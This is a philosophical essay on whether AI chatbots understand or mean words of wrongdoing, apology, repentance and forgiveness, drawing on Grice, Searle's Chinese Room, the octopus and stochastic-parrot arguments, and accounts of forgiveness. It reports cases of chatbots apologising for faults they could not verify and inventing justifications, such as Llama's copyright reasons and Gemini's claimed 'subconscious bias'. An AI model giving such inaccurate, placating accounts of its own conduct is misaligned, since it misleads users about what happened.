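# Whether AI systems understand wrongdoing, repentance and forgiveness when they use the words

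## What is being asked: using, understanding and meaning moral words

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Chatbots that run on them, such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, readily apologise, explain why an act was wrong and advise people on whether to forgive. Philosophers disagree about whether moral words mean anything when a chatbot produces them. Some hold that the words are empty because nobody means anything by them, while others hold that words keep their ordinary meaning whoever or whatever produces them. They also disagree about whether using moral words well is enough to count as understanding them, or whether understanding also requires feeling or a life among other people.

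*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) gives an example from October 2024. A user told Copilot that it had answered a question wrongly "the other day" and that the error had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and that it understood how frustrating such a loss could be. It offered to look into the topic if the user named it, and to give the correct information "this time". It added that the user's trust was important to it and that it wanted to "help make things right".

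In Copilot's reply, "Sorry to hear that" is what a bystander says about somebody else's bad luck, without admitting fault. But "this time" implies that the earlier answer was wrong, and the offer to make things right suggests that the repair falls to Copilot. The user's message opened the conversation, so Copilot had no earlier answer in the chat to check. Most people would take a human adviser who answered in these words to be apologising, or close to it, but it is much less clear whether the same is true of Copilot.

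### Five things that can come apart

It sounds contradictory to say that Copilot understands the concept of an apology but doesn't grasp what "apology" means. A concept is roughly what a word expresses, so understanding the concept seems to be the same as grasping the word's meaning.

The apparent contradiction comes largely from an ambiguity in the phrase "having a concept", which Greenberg (2007) identifies in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*. The phrase can mean concept possession, which is being able to think thoughts that involve the concept, or concept mastery, which is grasping it fully. People often possess concepts that they have not mastered. Newton reasoned about the limits of mathematical series, frequently correctly, although his best attempts to explain what a limit is were confused. Judges arguably weighed expected utility in their opinions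 before most of them had encountered any economic theory. Greenberg's moral example is cruelty. A person who has mastered that concept is plausibly disposed to treat an act's cruelty as a reason not to do it. Yet we still describe someone who sees no such reason as thinking that the act is cruel.

For Greenberg, mastering a concept means having a set of dispositions that amount to a tacit appreciation of what makes it the concept it is. Which dispositions these are depends on one's theory of concepts. If a concept's links with other concepts define it, a person who has mastered it is disposed to draw the defining inferences when the question comes up, such as from "John walks" to "John moves". If its reference defines it, she is disposed to make judgements that track the things it refers to. Either way, she need not be able to put her understanding into words, and she may make mistakes when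 she is tired or drunk. Chatbots often define moral terms very well, but neither a good definition nor an occasional mistake settles whether they have mastered the concept.

Greenberg's examples all concern people, who plainly have thoughts. They show that possessing a concept takes less than mastering it, but not how little it takes, or whether a language model has any thoughts in which a concept could figure. Greenberg considers the objection that everyday talk of half-understood concepts is only a convenient way of speaking, and argues that there is no good theoretical reason to dismiss such talk. A reason is easier to find with chatbots, since people also say, loosely, that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. He tentatively proposes that a thinker possesses a concept partly by being responsible to the standards that go with it, including standards she is not disposed to meet. It is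 hard to say what could make Copilot responsible to the standards for "sorry".

The Copilot exchange conflates five things: possession, mastery, producing a word, the word's having a meaning, and performing the act that the word names.

Even a parrot or a recording can produce a word. The word's meaning depends on a language and its speakers, so a card printed with "Sorry, we are closed" has the same meaning whether or not anyone is there to say it. Apologising, promising and forgiving are speech acts, things people do in saying something, but the words alone do not guarantee that the act is performed. A lecturer who writes "I apologise" on the board as an example of English grammar has not apologised to anyone.

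The five are not stages that each require the one before. Magnus and colleagues mention the recorded apology for the delay in a bank's telephone queue. The recording produces meaningful words but has no concepts, yet it is natural to say that the bank has apologised through it, if only in a perfunctory way. A small child who says sorry because her mother told her to may manage an apology of sorts with only a slight grasp of what an apology is. A moral philosopher who has fully mastered the concept of forgiveness still cannot forgive an injury done to a stranger, because on the usual view only the victim can do that.

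So we can describe what Copilot did in several ways, rather than with a single yes or no. Copilot certainly produced English words. It might have done so without any concept of what they mean, as the recording does. It might have the concept of an apology without having mastered it, much as Newton had the concept of a limit. It might even have mastered the concept and still be unable to apologise, because it lacks feelings, intentions or a place in the user's moral world. Or the reply might count as an apology from Microsoft, whatever Copilot understands, if the company meant its product to speak for it in such cases.

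### Wrongdoing

Apology, repentance and forgiveness all presuppose that somebody did something wrong. If the user found out the next morning that Copilot's answer had been right and that they had lost the $130 by misreading it, Copilot would have nothing to apologise for or repent of, and the user would have nothing to forgive. A speaker who confuses wrongdoing with something similar will therefore get the other three concepts wrong too.

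Harm is the concept closest to wrongdoing, but either can occur without the other. Bovens (2021), in *Reconciliation*, gives an example of each case. A doctor chooses the treatment that all the medical evidence favours, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen. The doctor did no wrong, so although she may well be sorry about the outcome, she owes no apology for what she did. Another doctor commits a grave wrong but causes no harm when he gives a patient what he believes is an overdose, to clear space on the ward, and the drug unexpectedly cures her.

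Even when wrong and harm occur together, they can differ in size, and Bovens suggests that they call for different kinds of amends: a public admission of wrongdoing conveys respect to the victim, while a payment repairs the damage. Someone who refunded the user's $130 would have repaired the harm without admitting any wrongdoing.

We also need to separate accidents from mistakes. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher of language, did this in 1956 with a pair of stories, which The Spectator's *The philosophical puzzles of the British Socrates* retells. Two neighbours keep their donkeys in one field. In the first story, one of them takes a dislike to his own donkey and decides to shoot it, but shoots his neighbour's by mistake because he thinks it is his. In the second, he aims at the right donkey, but it moves as he fires and he hits his neighbour's by accident. The neighbour loses a donkey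 in both stories, but the man should explain different things to him. After the mistake, he has to explain why he did not look more carefully at the animal, and after the accident, why he fired with a second donkey so close.

People accused of wrongdoing may offer a justification or an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* illustrates the difference with someone who walks off with a pear from a fruit stand. If she owns the stand, she has a justification, and despite appearances she did nothing wrong. If her neighbour owns it, she did something wrong, but she has an excuse if facts about her or her situation mean that she does not deserve blame. Many philosophers hold that forgiveness makes sense only where there is blame, so a complete excuse leaves nothing to forgive, although the Encyclopedia records some dissent.

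People find parts of this boundary hard to draw, so hesitating over them would not set a chatbot apart from people. Bovens discusses a parent who misses an appointment because a child has suddenly fallen ill. The parent chose rightly but still seems to owe the other person something. Bovens leaves open whether that is an apology or only an expression of regret.

The user's loss was a harm, but whether it was also a wrong depends on facts that the exchange leaves out. Copilot's earlier answer may have been the best the available information allowed. The user may have acted on it despite a warning to check. Microsoft may have released a product it knew to be unreliable on such questions, in which case the wrong was the company's. It is also disputed whether Copilot is the kind of thing that can commit a wrong. Someone who understood wrongdoing well would notice that these questions were open.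 Copilot asked for the topic so that it could supply correct information, but did not ask how the loss happened.

### Repentance

Repentance is a wrongdoer's response to a wrong that she recognises as her own. Much of its vocabulary comes from religion. Repentance is central to Christianity, yet Schmidt (2024), in *Repentance, Atonement, and Aquinas*, finds that recent scholarship has analysed it little. The Gospel Coalition's *The Christian and Repentance* gives a confessional definition with the usual parts: a heartfelt conviction of sin, contrition over the offence to God, and a turning away from the sinful way of life towards one that honours God. Fear of God's punishment is not contrition on this definition, because the penitent has to grieve over the offence itself.

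A secular version of repentance is directed at the victim instead of God, and still requires acknowledging the wrong, feeling sorrow over it and resolving to act differently. The point about fear also applies here, since a thief who is sorry only that the police caught him has not repented. But if the victim has died, a believer can still make amends to God through penance, whereas a secular penitent, as Bovens observes, often has to look for a substitute for the victim.

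The parts of repentance can occur separately. Sorrow without acknowledgement is common in public life. After Pope Benedict XVI's lecture at Regensburg in 2006, the Vatican regretted that certain passages could have sounded offensive to Muslims, and Bovens points out that regretting offence is not admitting fault. Copilot's "sorry to hear that" also expresses sorrow without admitting fault. Acknowledgement without resolve is rarer but understandable. The painter Gauguin, who left his family to work in Tahiti, might have admitted that he wronged them but said he would do it again.

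Resolve is the most puzzling part. Bovens analyses it for apologies, and his analysis fits repentance equally well. The offender must be someone who would act differently if she could go back in time, and who will act differently when a situation of the same moral kind arises. For example, a man who apologises for swindling an elderly woman cannot be planning to swindle another, or to start some other crooked scheme, but his apology does not commit him to giving up drink.

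Partners apologise to each other for faults that they expect to repeat, and the apologies do not seem fraudulent. Bovens contrasts this with a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised in 1983. A person will receive a million dollars if she intends, today, to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make her painfully ill for a day. She need not drink it. By tomorrow the money will be in the bank and she will have no reason to drink, and since she knows this now, it is hard to see how she can form the intention. Similarly, a person who knows that she will relapse seems unable to intend not to. It would follow that self-knowledge disqualifies a weak-willed person from apologising, while a self-deceived person with the same weakness can apologise freely. Bovens finds that conclusion hard to accept but admits that he has no settled answer to the argument. A chatbot with an accurate estimate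 of its own future error rate would face the same difficulty, if it can form intentions at all. Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher, set a test that goes beyond intention to what the penitent does when the same opportunity to do wrong returns.

### Forgiveness

Forgiveness comes from the victim. It differs from excusing because the forgiver still believes that the offender did wrong and was to blame. It also differs from condoning, where a person treats the act as not so bad, or disapproves of it but ignores it. It also doesn't require reconciliation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an offender who has secretly moved to Fiji and can't be contacted, but whose victim can still forgive him.

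Most modern accounts say that to forgive is to give up resentment, the anger a person feels at a wrong against her. Philosophers usually trace the idea to Joseph Butler, an English bishop who published two sermons on the subject in 1726, though the attribution is doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Butler thought resentment natural and innocent, and asked only that people keep it from growing into revenge. Later philosophers ask for more, but disagree about which feelings the victim must overcome. Some include only hostile feelings, such as the wish to see the offender suffer. Others add moral anger, and a few include sadness and disappointment.

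They mostly agree that the victim has to overcome her resentment for reasons, and through some effort or decision of her own. A victim who loses her resentment through a blow to the head has not forgiven anyone, and many philosophers think the same of a victim who takes a pill to remove it. Similarly, a chatbot that shows no resentment when a user insults it has not thereby forgiven the user, since it may never have had any resentment to overcome.

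Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, argues that resentment is based on judgements, so an account of forgiveness should say which judgement changes. She objects to treating resentment as a force to be driven out. To forgive, a person must still judge that the act was a serious wrong, that the offender is a member of the moral community of whom one can expect better, and that the victim ought not to suffer such treatment. Giving up any of these judgements produces only an imitation of forgiveness. For example, someone who says "you really can't expect any better of her" has lowered their opinion of the offender without forgiving her.

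On Hieronymi's account, the victim changes her view of the past act's present significance. A wrong that nobody has repudiated leaves in force the claim that it is acceptable to treat the victim this way. By resenting the wrong, the victim protests against that claim as a present threat. When the offender sincerely apologises, he withdraws the claim, and the victim no longer has grounds for protest, although the act was as wrong as ever. Hieronymi compares this to the way a marriage vow changes its significance after a spouse leaves, even if the spouse meant every word at the time. The victim has to believe only that the offender does not at present intend to do it again, and does not have to trust him from then on.

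Hieronymi calls her account a metaphorical sketch, and it covers only the forgiveness that follows an apology. It depends most on its least supported part, which is how a past event can go on making a claim. People do not resent accidents, she says, because an accident has no author and so expresses no view of anyone's worth. If she is right, and Copilot's wrong answer was nobody's act in this sense, then there was no claim for Copilot to withdraw by saying "sorry".

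A third group of accounts compares forgiveness to the release of a debt. A creditor who says "I forgive the loan" cancels it, and on this view a victim who says "I forgive you" likewise changes what the two people owe each other. She may release the offender from further apology or restitution, or give up her own right to keep blaming him. Forgiving is then a speech act, and in some versions it requires little or no feeling. The political theorist P. E. Digeser describes a political forgiveness of this kind, in which a government pardons a criminal or waives a debt regardless of what anyone feels.

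A victim can say the words of forgiveness and go on hating. Marilyn McCord Adams, a philosopher of religion, therefore distinguishes performative forgiveness from forgiveness from the heart. Other philosophers have concluded that the practice is too varied for any single theory. They may well be right, and in that case whether a machine could forgive has no single answer. On the resentment account, it depends on whether the machine can feel resentment. On Hieronymi's account, it depends on whether anything could count as a threat to the machine's worth. On the debt account, it depends on whether anyone could owe the machine something, and whether it has the authority to let the debt go.

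The same split appears if the user is the one who forgives. If the user had replied "never mind", they could have meant that they had been briefly annoyed and no longer were. They could also have been waiving a claim to $130, although it is doubtful that Copilot could ever have owed the money, and Microsoft was not in the conversation.

### Thought, feeling, will and social relations

Bovens divides a genuine apology into cognitive, emotional, motivational and attitudinal parts. The attitudinal part is humility, which includes letting the victim decide whether to accept the apology. This humility concerns the relationship between two people, so it can count as social, and the motivational part can be classed under the will. The same division extends to the other concepts.

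| Concept | Cognitive | Emotional | Volitional | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing | Telling a wrong apart from harm, accident and excuse | Resentment in the victim and guilt in the offender; philosophers dispute whether the judgement requires any feeling | Treating an act's wrongness as a reason not to do it | The act violates a claim that someone has on the agent |
| Apology | Recognising one's own fault | Remorse, and sympathy with the victim | Willingness to act differently and make amends | Humble address to the victim, who may accept or refuse |
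| Repentance | Acknowledging the wrong as one's own | Sorrow over the wrong itself, as opposed to fear of the consequences | Resolve to turn away from acts of that kind | Amends to the victim or a substitute; in religious versions, a return to God |
| Forgiveness | Still judging the act wrong and the offender responsible; for Hieronymi, no longer seeing the act as a present threat | Overcoming resentment, which is the core of most accounts | Forswearing resentment or revenge, for reasons | Releasing the offender from a debt; normally open only to the victim |

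Chatbots are most likely to succeed in the cognitive column, because it consists of distinctions that a system can draw in words. But the columns are not fully independent. Hieronymi holds that resentment depends on judgements, which connects the emotional column to the cognitive one. Greenberg's remarks on cruelty connect the cognitive column to the will. If mastering a moral concept includes being disposed to see reasons for acting, then a system that sorted cruel acts from kind ones perfectly, but saw no reason to prefer either, would fall short of mastery even in the cognitive column.

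### How a language model comes to apologise

Training explains why Copilot's wording was likely. Developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). Human writing contains many complaints followed by expressions of regret, so a complaint becomes a strong cue for such expressions. At this stage the model only continues text, and developers train it further on feedback to turn it into an assistant. People write sample replies, or compare two candidate replies and mark the better one, and the model is adjusted to make replies like the favoured ones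 more probable. Often a second model, trained to predict people's preferences, scores the replies. Raters probably favour a polite and concerned answer to an upset customer over a curt one, and Magnus and colleagues cite research in which users preferred chatbot apologies that contained explanation and empathy. If so, feedback strengthens the tendency to apologise that the model learned from the text. Neither stage ensures that an apology follows an actual fault, although developers can ask raters to mark down apologies that have no basis.

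Other exchanges that Magnus and colleagues collected fit this picture. In October 2024 a user asked Google Gemini for a story about a surgeon and then asked why the surgeon was a man. Gemini apologised for perpetuating a stereotype and blamed "a subconscious bias on my part". A chastened person might say this, but it is doubtful that the phrase accurately describes a computer program. The following month a version of Meta's Llama model told a user that it could not provide links to its sources, gave reasons to do with copyright and endorsement, and closed with a stock apology for the inconvenience. When the user objected that the reasons made no sense, Llama withdrew them and said it should not have made those claims. That last apology at least concerned something the system had done within the conversation. Magnus and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and warn that other versions,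 or the same chatbot on another day, will respond differently.

They also observe that chatbots tend to apologise because a user has complained, whether or not the complaint has any basis, and conclude that the programs are echoing what people say. That is hard to dispute as an account of where the words come from, but it does not settle whether the words are empty. Children also learn to say sorry by imitation and correction, some time before they know what they are sorry for. Children later come to mean it, so those who think Copilot's "sorry" is empty have to say what children acquire that Copilot lacks.

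## The view that the words are empty because nothing is meant by them

An embezzler who apologises in court only to get a lighter sentence is insincere, but he means something by his words. He wants the judge to believe that he is sorry, and to believe it because he has said so. Some philosophers and linguists hold that a chatbot has no such intention when it apologises. On their view, "sorry" has its ordinary meaning in English, but nobody meant anything by it when Copilot produced it, so the reply had only the form of an expression of regret.

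Magnus and colleagues take this view and call chatbot apologies bullshit. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as statements made with indifference to whether they are true. Magnus and colleagues admit that this definition does not quite fit, because an apology can be sincere or insincere but not accurate or inaccurate. They consider widening it to include apologies made with indifference to who wronged whom. Copilot's reply would meet the wider definition, since Copilot accepted the user's account on trust.

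### Grice on meaning something by one's words

The best-known account of what it takes to mean something comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. *Meaning* (Grice 1957) starts from two uses of the verb "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, and nobody means anything by them. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted, and the conductor means something by them. Grice wanted to explain what the conductor contributes to this second kind of meaning.

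To mean something, a speaker must do more than intend to make somebody believe something. A man who leaves his enemy's handkerchief near the scene of a murder intends to make the detective believe something, but he has not told the detective anything. The speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise this intention, and even that is not enough. When Herod presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wanted her to believe that John was dead and to see that he wanted her to believe it. But he was showing her, not telling her, since the head would have convinced her even if she had come across it by chance. Grice makes the same point with a photograph that shows a man's wife being too familiar with somebody else. The husband will draw his own conclusions from the photograph however he comes by it. If a friend draws him a picture instead, he will learn something from it only if he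 takes the friend to be informing him and not just doodling.

Put together, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends

1. the utterance to produce some effect in a hearer, such as a belief;
2. the hearer to recognise that intention;
3. the hearer's recognition of it to be his reason for responding as she intends.

Philosophers call this combination a communicative intention. Expressions of regret fit the analysis well. A doctor who turns white on learning what her error did to a patient shows her regret much as spots show measles. But if she says "I am sorry", the patient has reason to believe her only because he thinks she is trying to tell him that she is sorry.

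For Copilot to have meant "I'm really sorry to hear that", it would have had to intend the user to believe that it was sorry. Defenders of the emptiness view say that it had no such intention, and that its training had made expressions of sympathy likely after such a complaint. The other two conditions then fail as well. The user could not recognise an intention that did not exist, and any belief that Copilot was sorry rested on a mistake. This explains why an apology that pleased a user at first can lose its effect once the user thinks about where it came from, because the words could persuade only through an intention that the user no longer believes was there.

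Copilot's "sorry" also lacked the kind of meaning that spots have when they mean measles. Spots are a sign of measles because they come with it, but chatbots tend to apologise when a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. The apology was therefore not a dependable sign that Copilot's earlier answer had been wrong.

Grice's conditions may be too strict, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes cases that seem not to meet them. A student who writes in an exam that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 is not trying to make the teacher believe it, because the teacher already does. A railway employee who announces the four o'clock train may not care whether any passenger believes her. Both seem to mean what they say. If so, Copilot's lack of any intention to influence the user would not show that its words were empty. But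 the student and the announcer understand their sentences, and according to the most famous argument about computers, a program cannot.

### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, discussed a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story does not mention it. Programs like Schank's could give the same answer by using stored information about restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

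Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first by their shapes. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which characters to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program and the characters he hands back answers. In time he follows the rules so well that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

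From outside, his Chinese answers are as good as his English ones, but he understands only the English. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding. The symbols have a syntax, or rules for combining them, but for him they have no semantics, or meaning.

The same argument applies to apologies. Suppose a woman outside the room hands in a note in Chinese saying that the man's last answer cost her a month's wages. He looks up the shapes and hands back characters that express deep regret. They may move her, but he does not know that he has apologised or that anyone has lost anything. A language model works with billions of learned numbers instead of a rulebook about restaurants, but Searle says that his argument does not depend on the details of the program. A person with enough time and paper could do the model's arithmetic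 by hand without learning anything about the woman's wages.

Researchers at Berkeley gave what became known as the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands. In the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the example makes us focus on "the wrong agent". Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system would not understand it either, because the system is just a part of him.

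That last step is doubtful. A whole can lack what one of its parts has, so Searle needs a reason to think that if the memorised system understood anything, the man who memorised it would too. He adds that the Chinese part of the man knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", but this is the point his critics dispute. His argument is stronger when he asks what evidence there is that the system understands. His critics can point only to the quality of its answers, and whether good answers are enough is the question at issue. The Chinese Room therefore shows that good answers do not prove understanding, but not that a system which gives them lacks it.

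How one judges this depends largely on one's theory of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's wider target is functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its causal role, not because of what it is made of. For a functionalist, the man in the room is no more important than a single nerve cell in a brain. Searle objects that even a system of water pipes that copied every connection in a Chinese speaker's brain would not understand Chinese, because it would copy the pattern of the brain's activity without the brain's power to produce thought.

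Two other replies matter for present-day chatbots. Some of Schank's colleagues proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more meaningless shapes, and he would presumably say the same of chatbots that accept photographs. Others pointed out that engineers might one day build machines with whatever powers the brain has. Searle agreed, because his claim was only that a program is not enough to make a machine think. He considered it an empirical question whether materials other than living tissue could produce thought. His position is therefore more reasonable than its reputation, but it provides no test for whether Copilot understands what it says.

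### Original and derived intentionality

Searle concluded that a computer's symbols are about something only in the minds of the people who program or use it. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, and now usually put his point as a distinction between two kinds. A person's belief that her brother is angry has original intentionality, because it is about her brother whether or not anyone interprets it. A road map has derived intentionality. Its lines are about roads because people made them and read them that way.

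On this view, Copilot's "sorry" is about the user's loss only in the derived sense, but it is unclear whom that meaning is derived from. Grice noticed a similar difficulty with traffic lights. The change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, yet it would be odd to say that somebody at the town council meant this by that particular change. He still thought there was some sort of reference to somebody's intentions, since somebody presumably set up the lights for that purpose. Microsoft also set up Copilot, but nobody there decided what it would tell people who had lost $130.

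Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that people or companies may speak through machines, much as a father speaks through the eight-year-old he sends to buy flour. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that usually nobody is speaking through a general-purpose chatbot in this way. If they are right, most of the derived meaning in Copilot's reply came from its reader. A user who knows English would find the same meaning in "I am sorry" if ants traced it in the sand. The comparison is imperfect because the ants would do it by luck, whereas Copilot produced the phrase because of how generations of people had used it. Some philosophers think a community's use of a word is enough to fix what it refers to, whoever produces it.

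### The octopus and the parrot

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this line of thought to language models in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place.

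The first islander notices nothing wrong during small talk. If she describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can reply that it is a cool idea, because it has seen similar replies to similar messages. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and it has seen no similar exchange to copy. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they define as the link between the words and something outside language, including what speakers intend.

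A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a stochastic parrot combines words according to how likely they are to occur together, without regard to what they mean. Magnus and colleagues quote the paper's claim that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind.

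Some parts of the argument have held up better than others. Chatbots now give sensible answers when asked how to fend off a bear with two sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that chatbots have read far more than two islanders' messages, including plenty about bears, and that a chatbot can give a useful answer without understanding it. That reply is fair, but the bear example was meant to show how a lack of meaning would eventually come to light, and without it the argument is harder to test. The claim about models of the world has also been challenged. Williams and Bayne cite studies in which the internal activity of models trained only on text mirrored the structure of real things, such as the relations between colours. They also point out that most leading systems now process images and sound, so an argument about text alone no longer covers them.

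### An octopus that apologises

Suppose that the octopus has read every letter of apology ever written, and every reply to one, but has never wronged anybody. Ben, one of the two islanders, has promised to warn the other, Ann, if he sees a storm coming. Ann complains that he sent no warning and that the wind has taken her roof. Answering as Ben, the octopus writes a good apology, in which it admits that the promise was broken, offers no excuse and leaves Ann to decide whether to forgive.

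As in the original story, the octopus has never seen a storm or a roof. It also cannot find out whether Ben saw the storm, so it would have sent an equally good letter if Ann had invented the agreement. The "I" in the letter is also wrong, because the octopus never made Ann a promise.

The octopus has never wronged anyone, but it is less clear that this matters. A girl who has never been cruel but has often been treated cruelly can know very well what an apology is for, because she has wanted one. The octopus has never been wronged either, but it might still have learned a good deal about wrongdoing. Williams and Bayne note that blind people can partly grasp the concept of red by learning what follows from something being red and what that rules out. They think that moral concepts such as wrongness depend less on the senses than colour concepts do, and that grasping them mainly takes sensitivity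 to such inferences. The octopus could learn from its letters that breaking a promise is usually wrong, that a good excuse lessens the blame, and that an apology for a small fault does not cover a large one. The octopus argument is therefore weaker when applied to wrongdoing than when applied to coconuts.

The octopus could, though, know one wrong at first hand. By cutting the cable and posing as Ben, it has deceived Ann and taken away her only companion. Its collection must include letters from impostors. If it had learned from them what wrongdoing is, it should be able to see that it owes Ann an apology of its own, apart from anything Ben did about the storm. If it could discuss every impostor in the letters but could not see that the same words applied to the cut cable, that would be good evidence that it had learned only what such letters usually say. If it just never mentioned the wrong,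 that would be weaker evidence, since it might see the wrong and not care.

Magnus and colleagues also argue that an apology requires the speaker to believe "I did it", and that copying other people's first-person sentences does not provide that belief. When you hear somebody say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. They grant that chatbots can sometimes convert pronouns correctly, but doubt that a chatbot has the self-awareness to keep track of what "I" refers to.

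Copilot seems to illustrate this, since it had only the user's word that it had ever answered the question. But people sometimes apologise on somebody else's word too. A guest who was too drunk to remember a party may apologise the next day for what his friends tell him he said, and he can mean it because he believes he was the man they describe. Copilot would need a comparable belief about the system that answered "the other day". Whether it has one is harder to determine than whether it can use "I" in a sentence, and the wording of its reply does not settle it.

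### Why the words sound meant

In 2025 the philosopher Luciano Floridi used the phrase "semantic pareidolia" to explain why so many people hear these words as meant, even if nobody means anything by them. Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in clouds or electrical sockets. In a passage that Magnus and colleagues quote, Floridi warns that people will likewise see "meaning where there is only correlation".

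In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose a similar term, linguistic pareidolia, and connect it with ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. Users credited ELIZA with understanding and empathy that its workings did not justify. Until recently only people could hold a varied conversation, so it was reasonable to take fluent and fitting language as a sign of a mind. People may still do this even when they know they are talking to a program.

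The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think ELIZA is the wrong comparison for language models. They say the impression that ELIZA was a speaker soon wore off, whereas nothing in a conversation with a language model dispels it. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more convincing performance might only strengthen the illusion.

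Both sides are partly right. A cloud that looked like a face from every angle for an hour would deserve a closer look, but we would have to examine the cloud itself rather than our impression of it. Searle conceded in 1980 that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a sufficiently lifelike robot until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. Pareidolia explains why people would hear regret in Copilot's reply even if there were none, but it cannot show that there is none. Freire and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some attributions of mental states to machines may be correct.

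### Belief-like states

Williams and Bayne ask whether chatbots can assert things. The usual reasons for saying no are that chatbots lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other minds, and a proper relation to the rules of assertion. Williams and Bayne reply that each of these comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today has all of them only in part, yet it seems wrong to say that she has told us nothing. They call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots are capable of it too, though with different strengths and weaknesses from a toddler's.

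Williams and Bayne base their case for belief on experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal activity and the model then treated false statements as true. An internal state that tracks whether something is true and influences the model's output does part of what a belief does. For intentions, they cite a 2023 study of compact internal states that represent tasks, such as translating a text into Spanish. The researchers could make a model start or stop a task by changing these states. Williams and Bayne claim only that such states may play some of the role of intentions.

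A defender of the emptiness view can accept all this but say that these are the wrong states. A state that causes a model to translate into Spanish is about the text, whereas Grice's analysis requires an intention that the hearer recognise what the speaker is doing. Williams and Bayne concede that models reason unreliably about other minds, but suggest that proto-assertion may need only some sensitivity to what the audience knows. They set Searle's argument aside without answering it, because they assume that anybody who takes machine assertion seriously already accepts one of the replies to it.

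Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, two philosophers of language, doubt that speech acts come in degrees, so that something could be partly a promise or partly a bet. The idea of degrees looks more plausible for apologies, because people readily count a small child's prompted "sorry" as an apology of sorts. But the child's parents expect her to develop the other abilities that a full apology requires, and nobody has shown that a chatbot's partial abilities are developing into full ones.

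### What training on feedback adds

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose argument Williams and Bayne report, think that training can give a chatbot's words a function. A model that has only learned to predict text produces probable sentences, and its output may have no function beyond being probable. If developers then adjust the model so that its sentences are true or informative, being informative becomes part of the output's function. A chatbot's sentence might have a function without the chatbot intending anything, just as the heart has the function of pumping blood without intending to.

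Butlin and Viebahn do not conclude that chatbots make assertions. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It has a purpose and responds to correction, but it asserts nothing. They think this is because it has no interest in being believed. Unlike a speaker, it is no worse off if it loses its credibility. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks much else that chatbots have to some degree. For example, it cannot explain or defend its readings, or switch from informing to joking. They think we would be less sure that it asserted nothing if it could do these things.

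Critics of the emptiness view could therefore appeal to function instead of Grice's intentions, and some theories do explain an expression's meaning by its function. But the argument is much better for statements than for apologies. Even if the function of statements is to inform, because raters reward them for being true, the function of apologies is to soothe if raters reward them for being polite and soothing. Copilot's "sorry" would have soothed the user equally well if its earlier answer had been right. Magnus and colleagues expect that better chatbots might apologise only for real errors, and more fully for serious ones, although they would still deny that such a system felt remorse. An apology from such a system would at least be evidence of a mistake, as spots are evidence of measles, but Copilot would have needed to check what it had told the user before apologising.

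## The view that the words keep their public meaning whoever produces them

In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He had the same idea of both, knowing little more than that they were deciduous trees. But if he had pointed at an elm and called it a beech, he would have said something false, so his word "beech" referred to beeches and not to elms. Nothing in his head could explain this difference. He argued that speakers rely on one another. Foresters and botanists can tell the trees apart, and everybody else uses "beech" for whatever those people would call a beech. This is one of the best-known arguments for semantic externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community, not only on what is in the speaker's head.

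Some philosophers now apply externalism to language models. They think Copilot's "sorry" could mean what "sorry" ordinarily means because of where Copilot got the word, whether or not Copilot intended to communicate anything.

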